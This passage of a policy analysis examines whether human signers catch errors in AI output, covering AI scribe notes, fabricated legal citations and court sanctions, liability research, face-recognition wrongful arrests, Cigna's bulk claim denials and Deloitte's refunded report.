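The time a doctor spends on a draft is another possible measure. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 notes a day would spend an hour and a half editing. A malpractice insurer quoted by Healthcare Dive expects doctors to review less as they come to rely on scribes. Timing data could show this decline, and they can reveal that a doctor didn't read a note, since nobody can read 400 words in five seconds. They are weaker evidence that a doctor did read it, because a note may stay open for five minutes unread.

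The most direct evidence on whether review removes errors comes from older software that only turned speech into text. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, which shows that review before signing can be much more than a formality. But this result probably overstates what review does for an AI scribe's notes, because speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that look out of place, while a language model's mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of the note.

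Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should track errors after a note is signed, into later notes, referrals, orders and the summaries that other AI tools write. Their letter has no data of its own.

A hospital could adapt the Sydney method, using the recording of the visit in place of the observer. It would keep the AI's draft and the signed note, and ask clinicians who had not seen the patient to compare both with the recording, without telling them which version was which. The signer's miss rate would be the share of the draft's errors that remained in the signed note. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, the hospital would need almost 1,900 visits to collect 100 such drafts.

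Planting errors in the drafts would let a hospital measure how often doctors miss them with far fewer notes. Fox and colleagues scripted 30 consultations to include details that scribes tend to mishandle, but they were testing the software and nobody signed the notes. A hospital could give doctors similar drafts to sign after a simulated visit, where no error could reach a real patient. It would need to define what counts as an error beforehand, because a doctor who corrected every dangerous mistake but left the trivial ones could have a miss rate near zero under one definition and a high one under another.

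## The court record: has certification reduced fabricated citations?

Errors in signed clinical notes mostly go unrecorded, but when opponents or court staff find errors in filings, judges describe them in public decisions. Some American judges have required certificates since 2023 while others have relied on Rule 11 alone, so these decisions could show whether certificates work. But they include only the fabricated citations that courts caught, and nobody appears to have used them to compare the two groups of judges.

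### What gets into Charlotin's database

Most published counts come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, with exceptions for a few decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Each entry records who used the AI, the kind of error and what the court did about it.

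Charlotin's count is too low because it only includes errors that a judge noticed and mentioned in a decision Charlotin could find. If an opponent spots an invented case and the lawyer withdraws the filing within the 21 days that Rule 11 allows, there is no decision to count. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge warned a plaintiff without establishing whether any citation was false, and Charlotin's checking software later found at least two that were.

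Charlotin still finds more cases than the commercial publishers do. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares his 1,058 US cases in early June with the 889 that carried a warning label on Lexis and the 797 on Westlaw, the two main paid legal databases. Much of the gap is in state courts, where he had about 340 cases and Westlaw had 152.

The database also records invented cases much more reliably than subtler errors. Of the 44 American decisions it listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 41 involved at least one invented authority, and the other three involved only false quotations or misdescriptions of real cases. Such errors may be rarer, but they are also harder for a court to notice.

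About 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves. The software vendor Vaquill counted 885 of these in October 2026, against 587 involving lawyers. The split was similar a year earlier, at 160 to 114. These counts don't show which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes.

### The count by quarter

Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. Robert gives worldwide counts for each quarter of 2026. The table combines the two sources. Its American figures for 2026 are estimates that assume two-thirds of worldwide cases are American, as they were in October.

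| Period | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, average per quarter from April | – | 4 |
| 2024, average per quarter | – | 9 |
| 2025, average per quarter | – | 131 |
| 2026, first quarter | 462 | about 310 |
| 2026, second quarter | 435 | about 290 |
| 2026, third quarter | 376 | about 250 |
| 2026, fourth quarter to 23 November | 117 | about 80 |

In July Langham described the growth as stark, and in November Charlotin reported a decline. Both were right, because there were more American cases in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the quarterly count peaked at the start of the year and has fallen since. The estimates for those seven months add up to about 670, close to Langham's 668.

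The size of the fall is uncertain because Charlotin finds some decisions long after courts issue them. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives his total on 16 December 2025 as 690. By November 2026 he had 944 decisions dated before 2026. Courts probably issued about 75 of the extra 254 in the last two weeks of December, so he must have found roughly 180 late, or about a fifth of all decisions issued by mid-December. The third-quarter count could therefore still rise almost to the level of the second. The fourth quarter was heading for only about 200 decisions, and late finds at that rate wouldn't explain so low a count, though the latest weeks are always the least complete.

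Other counts also show rapid growth up to early 2026. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* found 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 225 in the first quarter of 2026. Law360 Canada (2026) reports seven Canadian decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In Britain, Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October.

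Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The best direct test of that explanation covers earlier models and does not support it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% were false with the earliest models and 1.23% with the best version from 2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of at least one false citation at the 2024 rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Liu and colleagues predicted that better models alone would not fix the problem. The falling counts since then suggest that they were too pessimistic, but they did not test the models that people used for most of 2026.

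### Why the counts can't test certificates

No published study appears to have compared courts with and without a certification rule, or the same court before and after adopting one. The raw counts can't replace such a study because too much else changed at the same time.

The biggest change was the growth in AI use. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. AI-assisted filings may also cite more. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that AI-flagged complaints by people representing themselves had a median citation density 51% higher than complaints from before generative AI, excluding those written on standard court forms. If AI use rose eighteenfold and each AI-assisted filing had 50% more citations, fabricated citations would rise 27-fold even if everyone checked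 as carefully as before. Certification could therefore have prevented thousands of fabricated citations even though the total rose sharply.

Courts have also become better at noticing fabricated citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth in cases, because people would then have since found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But later searches can find only the decisions that courts issued, and a fabricated citation that the judge missed in 2023 led to no decision about it.

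Publicity affects the count too, because Charlotin relies partly on other people to refer cases to him. He gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months and gives fewer now. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, he says keeping up the database is "starting to feel a bit too much". If he or his helpers search less, the count will fall even if the filings are no better.

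Comparing courts that require certificates with courts that don't could also mislead. Judges who have already received an invented case are probably more likely to demand certificates and to check the next brief. Courts that require certificates could therefore report more fabricated citations than other courts even if their filers submitted fewer.

It's also too early to see any effect of the rules adopted in 2026. The worldwide count was already lower in the second quarter, when Florida's rule was in force for only the last two weeks. Decisions also come months after filings, so many decisions from late 2026 will concern papers that lawyers signed under the old rules. The Fifth Circuit's best-known decision on the subject came about five months after the brief, and a Delaware judge ruled in November 2026 on a brief from 2025.

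The signer model predicts that invented cases will decline faster than misdescriptions of real ones. This may be happening, since judges increasingly report false quotations from real cases. But better software would produce the same pattern, because an AI model that can look up cases stops inventing them before it stops misreading them.

A better study would include filings that nobody had complained about. Researchers could draw random samples from Florida courts before and after June 2026, and from a neighbouring state without a rule, then look up every citation. If 1% of filings contained a fabricated citation and the rule halved that, they would need about 4,700 filings per group to be reasonably sure of detecting the change. Software could do most of the checking. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a proposal in Texas for signers to represent that their citations, quotations and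 holdings are not fabricated, and one from the State Bar of California for lawyers to verify their authorities. Either rule, if adopted, would allow another before-and-after comparison.

### *Fletcher v. Experian*

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had considered and dropped a certification rule in 2024, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in a reply brief. Heather Hersh had signed the brief in an appeal about sanctions against a colleague at her firm. One of the fabricated quotations was attributed to the opponent's brief. The cited decisions were real, so checking that each one existed would have found nothing wrong.

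In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges didn't believe her, searched the free databases she later named, and could not find the quotations in any of them. She did not admit to using AI until they asked directly, and then said it had only helped to organise her arguments. The court concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief and that she had taken no steps to verify it. It ordered her to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

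The court punished her without needing a certificate, using its power under the federal appellate rules to discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and its inherent power to sanction abuse of the judicial process. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that the existing rules were well equipped for such cases. They are plainly adequate for punishment, but they may not deter lawyers. In the same opinion, Elrod described fabricated citations as a problem that is "getting worse—not better" despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges.

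A footnote gives some reason to doubt that a certificate would have done more. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case. The judge imposed no fine, but warned that similar conduct would probably bring one. Hersh then swore in a declaration that the firm had taken measures to reinforce professional standards, including discussions about diligence and candour. She filed the brief in *Fletcher* about three months later. A sworn statement after a personal warning is a stronger reminder than any court clerk's form, and it didn't prevent this brief, though one lawyer can't show what certificates do on average.

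### Typical sanctions and who pays

Most people who file fabricated citations get a warning or something else short of a fine. Of the 44 American decisions from January 2026, 21 resulted in a warning and only three in an order to pay money. Courts warned 16 of the 25 people who represented themselves, but only five of the 18 defence or civil lawyers. Other lawyers had to tell their clients what had happened, take a training course or answer to a bar association.

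According to Langham's figures, 97 of the 524 American cases in 2025 (19%) led to a monetary sanction, compared with 58 of the 668 in 2026 up to late July (9%). Referrals for professional discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still open, so the final shares for that year will be higher. But there is no sign in these figures that signers face heavier penalties in the average case, even though courts now impose some much larger ones.

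The usual fine is a few thousand dollars. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that Oregon's Court of Appeals set a charge for each infraction in December 2025 and fined a Portland lawyer $2,000. The same article puts penalties for the first quarter of 2026 at about $145,000, an average of only about $310 for each decision that Charlotin dates to that quarter. Awards of an opponent's legal fees can cost much more. UIC Law Library describes a Chicago case in which a lawyer had to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500 to the other side's lawyers after a motion misrepresented the law 14 times.

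Clients can also lose out, as happened in three cases where the client had not signed the brief. In Charlotin's entries for January 2026, judges struck one client's brief and removed the client's out-of-state lawyer, and an Israeli court refused to award legal costs to a party that had won. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute, so the plaintiffs needed a new one.

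Courts treat the other lawyers on a brief less consistently. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. Two received sanctions of $3,000. The judge did not fine the third, who was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in that court who helps out-of-state colleagues file there. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

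This seems fair to someone who had little time and told the truth. It also gives other lawyers a reason to be candid, which would have saved the judges in *Fletcher* a lot of searching. But local counsel is supposed to provide a second check. If lawyers can file an unread brief and avoid a fine by accepting the blame afterwards, they have less reason to insist on getting the next one a day earlier. A finding of misconduct is still a real penalty, so some incentive remains. Judges elsewhere have been less forgiving, and Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that more of them are expressing frustration with "non-offending counsel" as well as the lawyers who made the mistakes.

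### Which lawyers get caught

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database up to October 2025, involving 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of cases and the defence in 31%. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Six involved Westlaw's own AI tools, so using a paid legal product did not always prevent errors.

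Pfefferkorn's figures show who gets caught, which is useful for deciding where to send help, but they can't show that a sole practitioner is likelier to file a fabricated citation than a lawyer at a large firm. Small firms may account for many of the cases because they have less time, fewer staff to check citations and less money for databases. But large firms may also be better at keeping mistakes out of the record, for example by correcting a brief before the judge rules on it. And lawyers in small firms make up a large part of the American profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if everyone were equally careless.

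Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. Some of those filings may have predated the first reprimand, so this doesn't clearly show that sanctions fail to deter. Pfefferkorn suggests that making all lawyers aware that AI tools make mistakes may require a declaration in every case, in every kind of court. She also expects some lawyers to sign it and file a tainted brief anyway. She later told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

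Better data would help settle whether certification has reduced fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that Congress require the federal courts' administrative office to report every AI-related sanction and fee award. That would end the dependence on one researcher. The reports would still cover only what judges caught, so random checks of ordinary filings would also be needed.

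### Checks that don't depend on the signer

Certification relies on the person who may have skipped the check to confirm that it was done. Courts could instead ask for something that is hard to produce without checking the citations, or do the check themselves.

| Check | Invented case | Real case misdescribed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Caught if the signer looks it up | Caught if the signer reads it | Very little, unless the signer does the work |
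| Attached copies | Usually caught | Missed until somebody reads the copy | Filer's time and some database fees |
| Automatic lookup | Nearly always caught | Missed | Staff time spent on false alarms |
| AI that reads the cases | Usually caught | Often caught | More false alarms, and access to full texts |

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a proposal by Shay Elbaum that filers should attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. Unpublished decisions are harder for others to find, so an invented one is more likely to go unnoticed. A filer who looks for a copy of an invented case will find that none exists. But a filer can also get AI to invent the copy, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. A link to the decision in a database that the court trusts would be harder to fake. Neither requirement would have helped in *Fletcher*, where the authorities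 were real and mostly published.

Attaching copies of cited decisions takes a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription a few minutes. Without a subscription it can be expensive, because many decisions aren't free online and commercial providers may charge up to $100 a query, as Liu and colleagues report. A court that required copies would need to provide access or make exceptions, or it would penalise poor litigants for citing real cases. This is less of a problem in Canada, where the free national database, CanLII, is nearly complete for decisions since 2001. A tribunal there could reasonably tell a self-represented party to run a simple search.

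A free service from the non-profit Free Law Project already checks citations against more than 18 million in its CourtListener database and flags those it can't find (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, propose that courts try this kind of screening at or before filing. Filers would then learn of a problem before the opponent or the judge had to deal with it, even if they had not read the court's rules.

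The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs a month with 20 citations each, and ten of the briefs contain two invented cases each. The software flags all 20 invented cases, but it also flags about 400 real citations, or 2%, because its database lacks them. Only about one flag in 21 is a fabrication. At two minutes per flag, staff would spend 14 hours a month checking them. That is manageable for a court of this size, provided nobody treats a flag as proof. The court could also return the flags to the filers and ask for copies of only those cases, so other filers would not have to send any.

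Looking up a citation can't establish whether a real case supports the argument. Software that also reads the decisions can try to check this. Liu and colleagues tested several such systems on excerpts from old appellate briefs in which they had planted errors, together with some AI-written descriptions of real cases. The system with the lowest miss rate, built on GPT-5, missed 16% of the errors overall. It missed 5% of altered quotations, 17% of misdescribed cases and 47% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Newer models should do better on the first two, but they can't check page numbers that aren't in the databases.

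It also raised many false alarms, with only 41% of its flags correct in a test where about a quarter of the citations contained an error. That share would be even smaller for real briefs, which contain far fewer errors. A system using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 76% of its flags but missed 37% of the errors. A court that wants to avoid accusing honest filers would choose the second system, while a lawyer checking a draft in private might prefer the first. Long briefs are a further obstacle. The GPT-5 system took about 15 steps on an excerpt that typically had two citations, and the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

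Misdescribed cases will probably be the harder problem, and deleting whatever a checker flagged is not enough to correct them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

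A court could ask filers to attach the page they rely on, with the passage marked. A judge could then check most citations in a minute or two without reading the whole decision. Filers could still pick a misleading passage, but they would have to open the case to find it.

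## Who is blamed when a signed decision is wrong

Courts can usually tell whom to sanction for a fabricated citation, because a lawyer signed the filing and could have looked the case up. Blame is harder to apportion when a person follows, or overrules, a machine that is normally better at the task. Researchers have asked outsiders to judge such situations, and a few real cases show who is held responsible.

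### How much responsibility observers give the operator

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University developed ResQu, a model that estimates a person's causal responsibility for an outcome. Roughly, it measures how much of the outcome cannot be predicted from the machine's output alone. If an operator does whatever an alarm system recommends, the system's output fully predicts the outcome, and the operator's share of responsibility is zero. An operator who often overrules the system, using information it lacks, has a larger share.

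*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to operators who respond to automated alerts. In one fault scenario, the alert system was so much more capable than the operator that a rational operator would always have followed it. The operator therefore had no causal responsibility under the model, but outside observers in the position of a manager assigned the operator much more. In all three scenarios, people also tended to assign more responsibility to another person than to themselves.

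This fits the idea of the moral crumple zone and suggests that signers will underestimate how much responsibility others assign to them. A doctor may think they only approved what the software wrote, while the patient thinks the doctor wrote it.

The observers were not necessarily wrong, because the model measures how much difference an operator makes on average, not whether the operator is to blame in a particular case. An operator who sees smoke and still trusts a silent alarm is at fault, however good the alarm usually is. But if operators contribute close to nothing on average, a rule requiring their signature will catch very few errors.

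Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, also compared the model with what people did and felt when they used an automated aid. The model described their behaviour and feelings well, except that people who were bad at the task and had a much better aid relied on it too little and took on too much responsibility. A rule that makes weak checkers anxious to show independent judgement could therefore make their decisions worse.

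### Mock jurors and the radiologist who missed a bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist being sued for missing either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Treatment came late, and the patient died. Michael Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI. In the others, AI had either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants were told how often the AI was wrong.

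Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's March 2026 follow-up, which used the same kind of case. This time the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. The radiologist read the scan either once, with the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing that result.

| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
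|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found it | nearly 75% |
| **2026 follow-up** | |
| AI found it, radiologist read once | nearly 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist read before and after | 53% |

The gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, so making the same mistake as the AI may not protect a radiologist much from blame. Overruling an AI that turns out to be right clearly increases the blame.

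Jurors have some reason to blame a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning. If software found the bleed, a careful reader probably could have too, and the radiologist had been warned. But jurors see only that one warning. Suppose software flags 100 scans and ten show a real bleed. A good radiologist has to dismiss the other 90, and may have done so correctly all year. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI gets everything right, and that hearing its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

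A radiologist who fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept every AI flag, which would send more healthy patients for further tests. Jurors might also punish a radiologist who accepts a false alarm that leads to unnecessary treatment, but the experiments did not test this.

The follow-up is the clearest evidence that a checking procedure can reduce blame without reducing errors. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, yet reading twice reduced blame to roughly the level for a radiologist who did not use AI. That can be fair, since negligence depends on whether the doctor took reasonable care, not only on whether the doctor was right. An independent first reading may also catch more errors in practice. Bernstein told the managed care journal AJMC (2026) that practices must weigh the extra time for two readings against the radiologist's lower legal risk. A practice that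 wanted only the legal protection could get it from a hurried first reading, unless the patient's lawyers obtained the timing data.

Mock jurors read a short summary, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Participants also judged only the radiologist, so their answers can't show how they would have divided the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the software company.

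### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a shoplifting he had nothing to do with, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a thief on security footage. Three people could have prevented the arrest. A witness picked Williams out of a photo line-up, a detective applied for a warrant, and a magistrate approved it. But Williams was in the line-up because the software had matched his face to the thief's. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes a lawsuit alleging that the detective also misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application. Each check depended on the one before, so the software's error passed through all of them.

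The city settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The new rules mostly limit what police can do with a match, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). Police may not hold a line-up based on a match alone, and a match plus a line-up identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. Before seeking a warrant, a detective must document other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off.

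The supervisors' signatures alone would probably have added little, because this is a visible second review of a file the detective prepared. The requirement for other evidence gives them something to check. The search form also helps because it records the image quality and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up as leads. If the software returned one photograph of a man and passed over five others, that is a reason to doubt the match. Police must give the form to the prosecutor if they charge anyone, so a defence lawyer may see it.

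The settlement also changed the rules for line-ups. Police may not reuse the photograph that the software found, witnesses see one photograph at a time, and nobody may tell them about the match. The department had to audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Williams said he was mostly happy with the settlement, although he had most wanted the police to stop using the technology. The city paid, and the ACLU's summary lists no payment by the detective and no obligations for the software's supplier.

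Detroit's rules apply only in Detroit. In August 2024, two months after the settlement, police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* reports that the warrant rested on a possible match from grainy images and a restaurant employee's choice from a photo line-up, a basis for arrest that Detroit's rules now forbid. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee grandmother at gunpoint while she was babysitting. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her complaint alleges police treated a facial recognition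 match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it.

A Kentucky case shows how a written rule can affect liability. Alain Vizcay Osorio's complaint says that the Florence Police Department already treated face matches only as leads, and accuses Detective Ryan Kilmer of arresting him for cheque fraud without adequately verifying his identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge let the suit against Kilmer proceed and denied him qualified immunity for now. Qualified immunity protects officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. The judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies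 wrongdoing.

Under US civil rights law, a city is liable for an officer's mistake only if the person harmed can trace the harm to the city's policy, custom or failure to train. According to Williams's lawsuit, Detroit had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in its dangers, and the city paid. If Florence's policy says what Osorio alleges, it makes the city look careful and the detective look like a rule-breaker. So a checking rule can move the blame from the employer to the signer even if officers ignore it.

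Training can matter in the same way. *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest* (Wilkins) describes how an officer in Reno, Nevada, held Jason Killinger for 12 hours after an AI camera system reported a "100 percent match". According to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026), the city's liability depends on how it prepared its officers. American cities usually cover damages awarded against their police, so an officer who loses such a case may not pay personally, though the prospect of years of litigation is still a penalty.

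CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology at over a dozen in recent years. Those cases can't show how often a detective's check worked without a count of the false matches that detectives rejected. If there were 14 such arrests, detectives stopped 99.86% of false matches if police investigated 10,000 of them, but only half if police investigated 28. The arrest count also omits people who pleaded guilty or never learned that software had picked them out. Detroit's forms could provide the number of rejected matches if the city published it.

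### Cigna's bulk denials

The lawsuits over Cigna's denials name the insurer, not the doctors who signed them. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) software picks out claims where the treatment does not match the listed diagnoses, and a doctor then denies them in batches. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time at the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

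Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors made that decision because they could approve or deny each claim. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects that reading. A promise that a doctor will decide does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

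The judge, Dale Drozd, also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of the California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software. He had to accept the patients' account as true at that stage, so the ruling establishes that a click alone would not be enough, but it doesn't settle whether Cigna's doctors did more than click.

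Under the same order, three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about the software. Cigna's medical officer swore that it had not processed their insurance claims. He based this on Cigna having no record of the letters it sends after such denials, and the three patients had no evidence to the contrary. Patients normally have no way of knowing how long a doctor looked at a claim. All six also lost their legal claims for the unpaid benefits, according to Cigna (2025) in its reply to the lawsuit.

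The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that only two named patients remained by August 2026. Under the schedule it proposes, lawyers would argue until March 2027 over whether those two can represent everyone affected. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which might include data on how long its doctors took. More than three years after the reporting, the court had not ordered Cigna to pay anyone or change its process. Until it does, any patients left with bills bear the loss. California and Arizona passed their laws on insurance denials in the meantime.

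Cigna can reasonably defend the process, but not the signature. It told Hilton (2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*) that PxDx is not AI, that it applies to common and fairly cheap tests and treatments, that it runs only after patients have received care, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. Five minutes of a doctor's time could well cost more than some of these claims are worth. But in that case an insurer could tell customers that software makes the decision and offer them an easy appeal to a doctor. Cigna instead had a doctor click, which let it say it had kept its promise that a doctor would decide.

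The difference from Kentucky may be that Kilmer allegedly ignored his department's rule, whereas Cigna's doctors used the system as their employer had designed it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that signers are less likely to be blamed for following a bad procedure than for neglecting a good one.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Deloitte Australia was held responsible for its mistake within months, probably because outsiders could check the errors. The government had hired the firm to review the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that Deloitte's report cited three academic works that did not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a court judgment.

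A researcher caught this after Deloitte's reviewers and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which accepted the report, had missed it (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). DEWR heard about the concerns through a journalist, and its emails show a deputy secretary demanding an answer from Deloitte the same day.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive. That is about 22% of the original contract, so taxpayers still paid roughly A$343,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In the letter, the firm also promised action under its internal policies, but it named no one responsible and described no new procedure. Unlike British audit reports, consulting reports don't need a named signer, so outsiders can't tell whether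 any individual faced consequences.

The corrected version, Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), says the changes do not affect the findings. That is plausible, since the review mainly compared an IT system with the rules it was meant to apply. The department's notice, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", while Tadros and Karp found more than a dozen deletions. In a report about whether a government system follows its rules, an invented quotation from a judge is worse than a bad footnote.

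The refund was large enough to justify checking the references. Looking up 150 references at five minutes each takes 12.5 hours, or about A$3,100 at an assumed A$250 an hour. That is worthwhile for the firm if skipping the check carries more than about a 3% chance of a A$97,000 refund. But a team on deadline has a reason to skip it, because the team saves the 12.5 hours and the firm pays any refund. Employer liability improves checking only if the employer passes the incentive on to the team, for example by refusing to release a report until someone has recorded a working link for every reference.

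Deloitte presumably reviews many reports a year, so one failure can't show how often its reviewers remove invented references before a client sees them. The firm could find out by counting the references that reviewers delete from drafts, or by planting a few false ones and seeing how many the reviewers catch.
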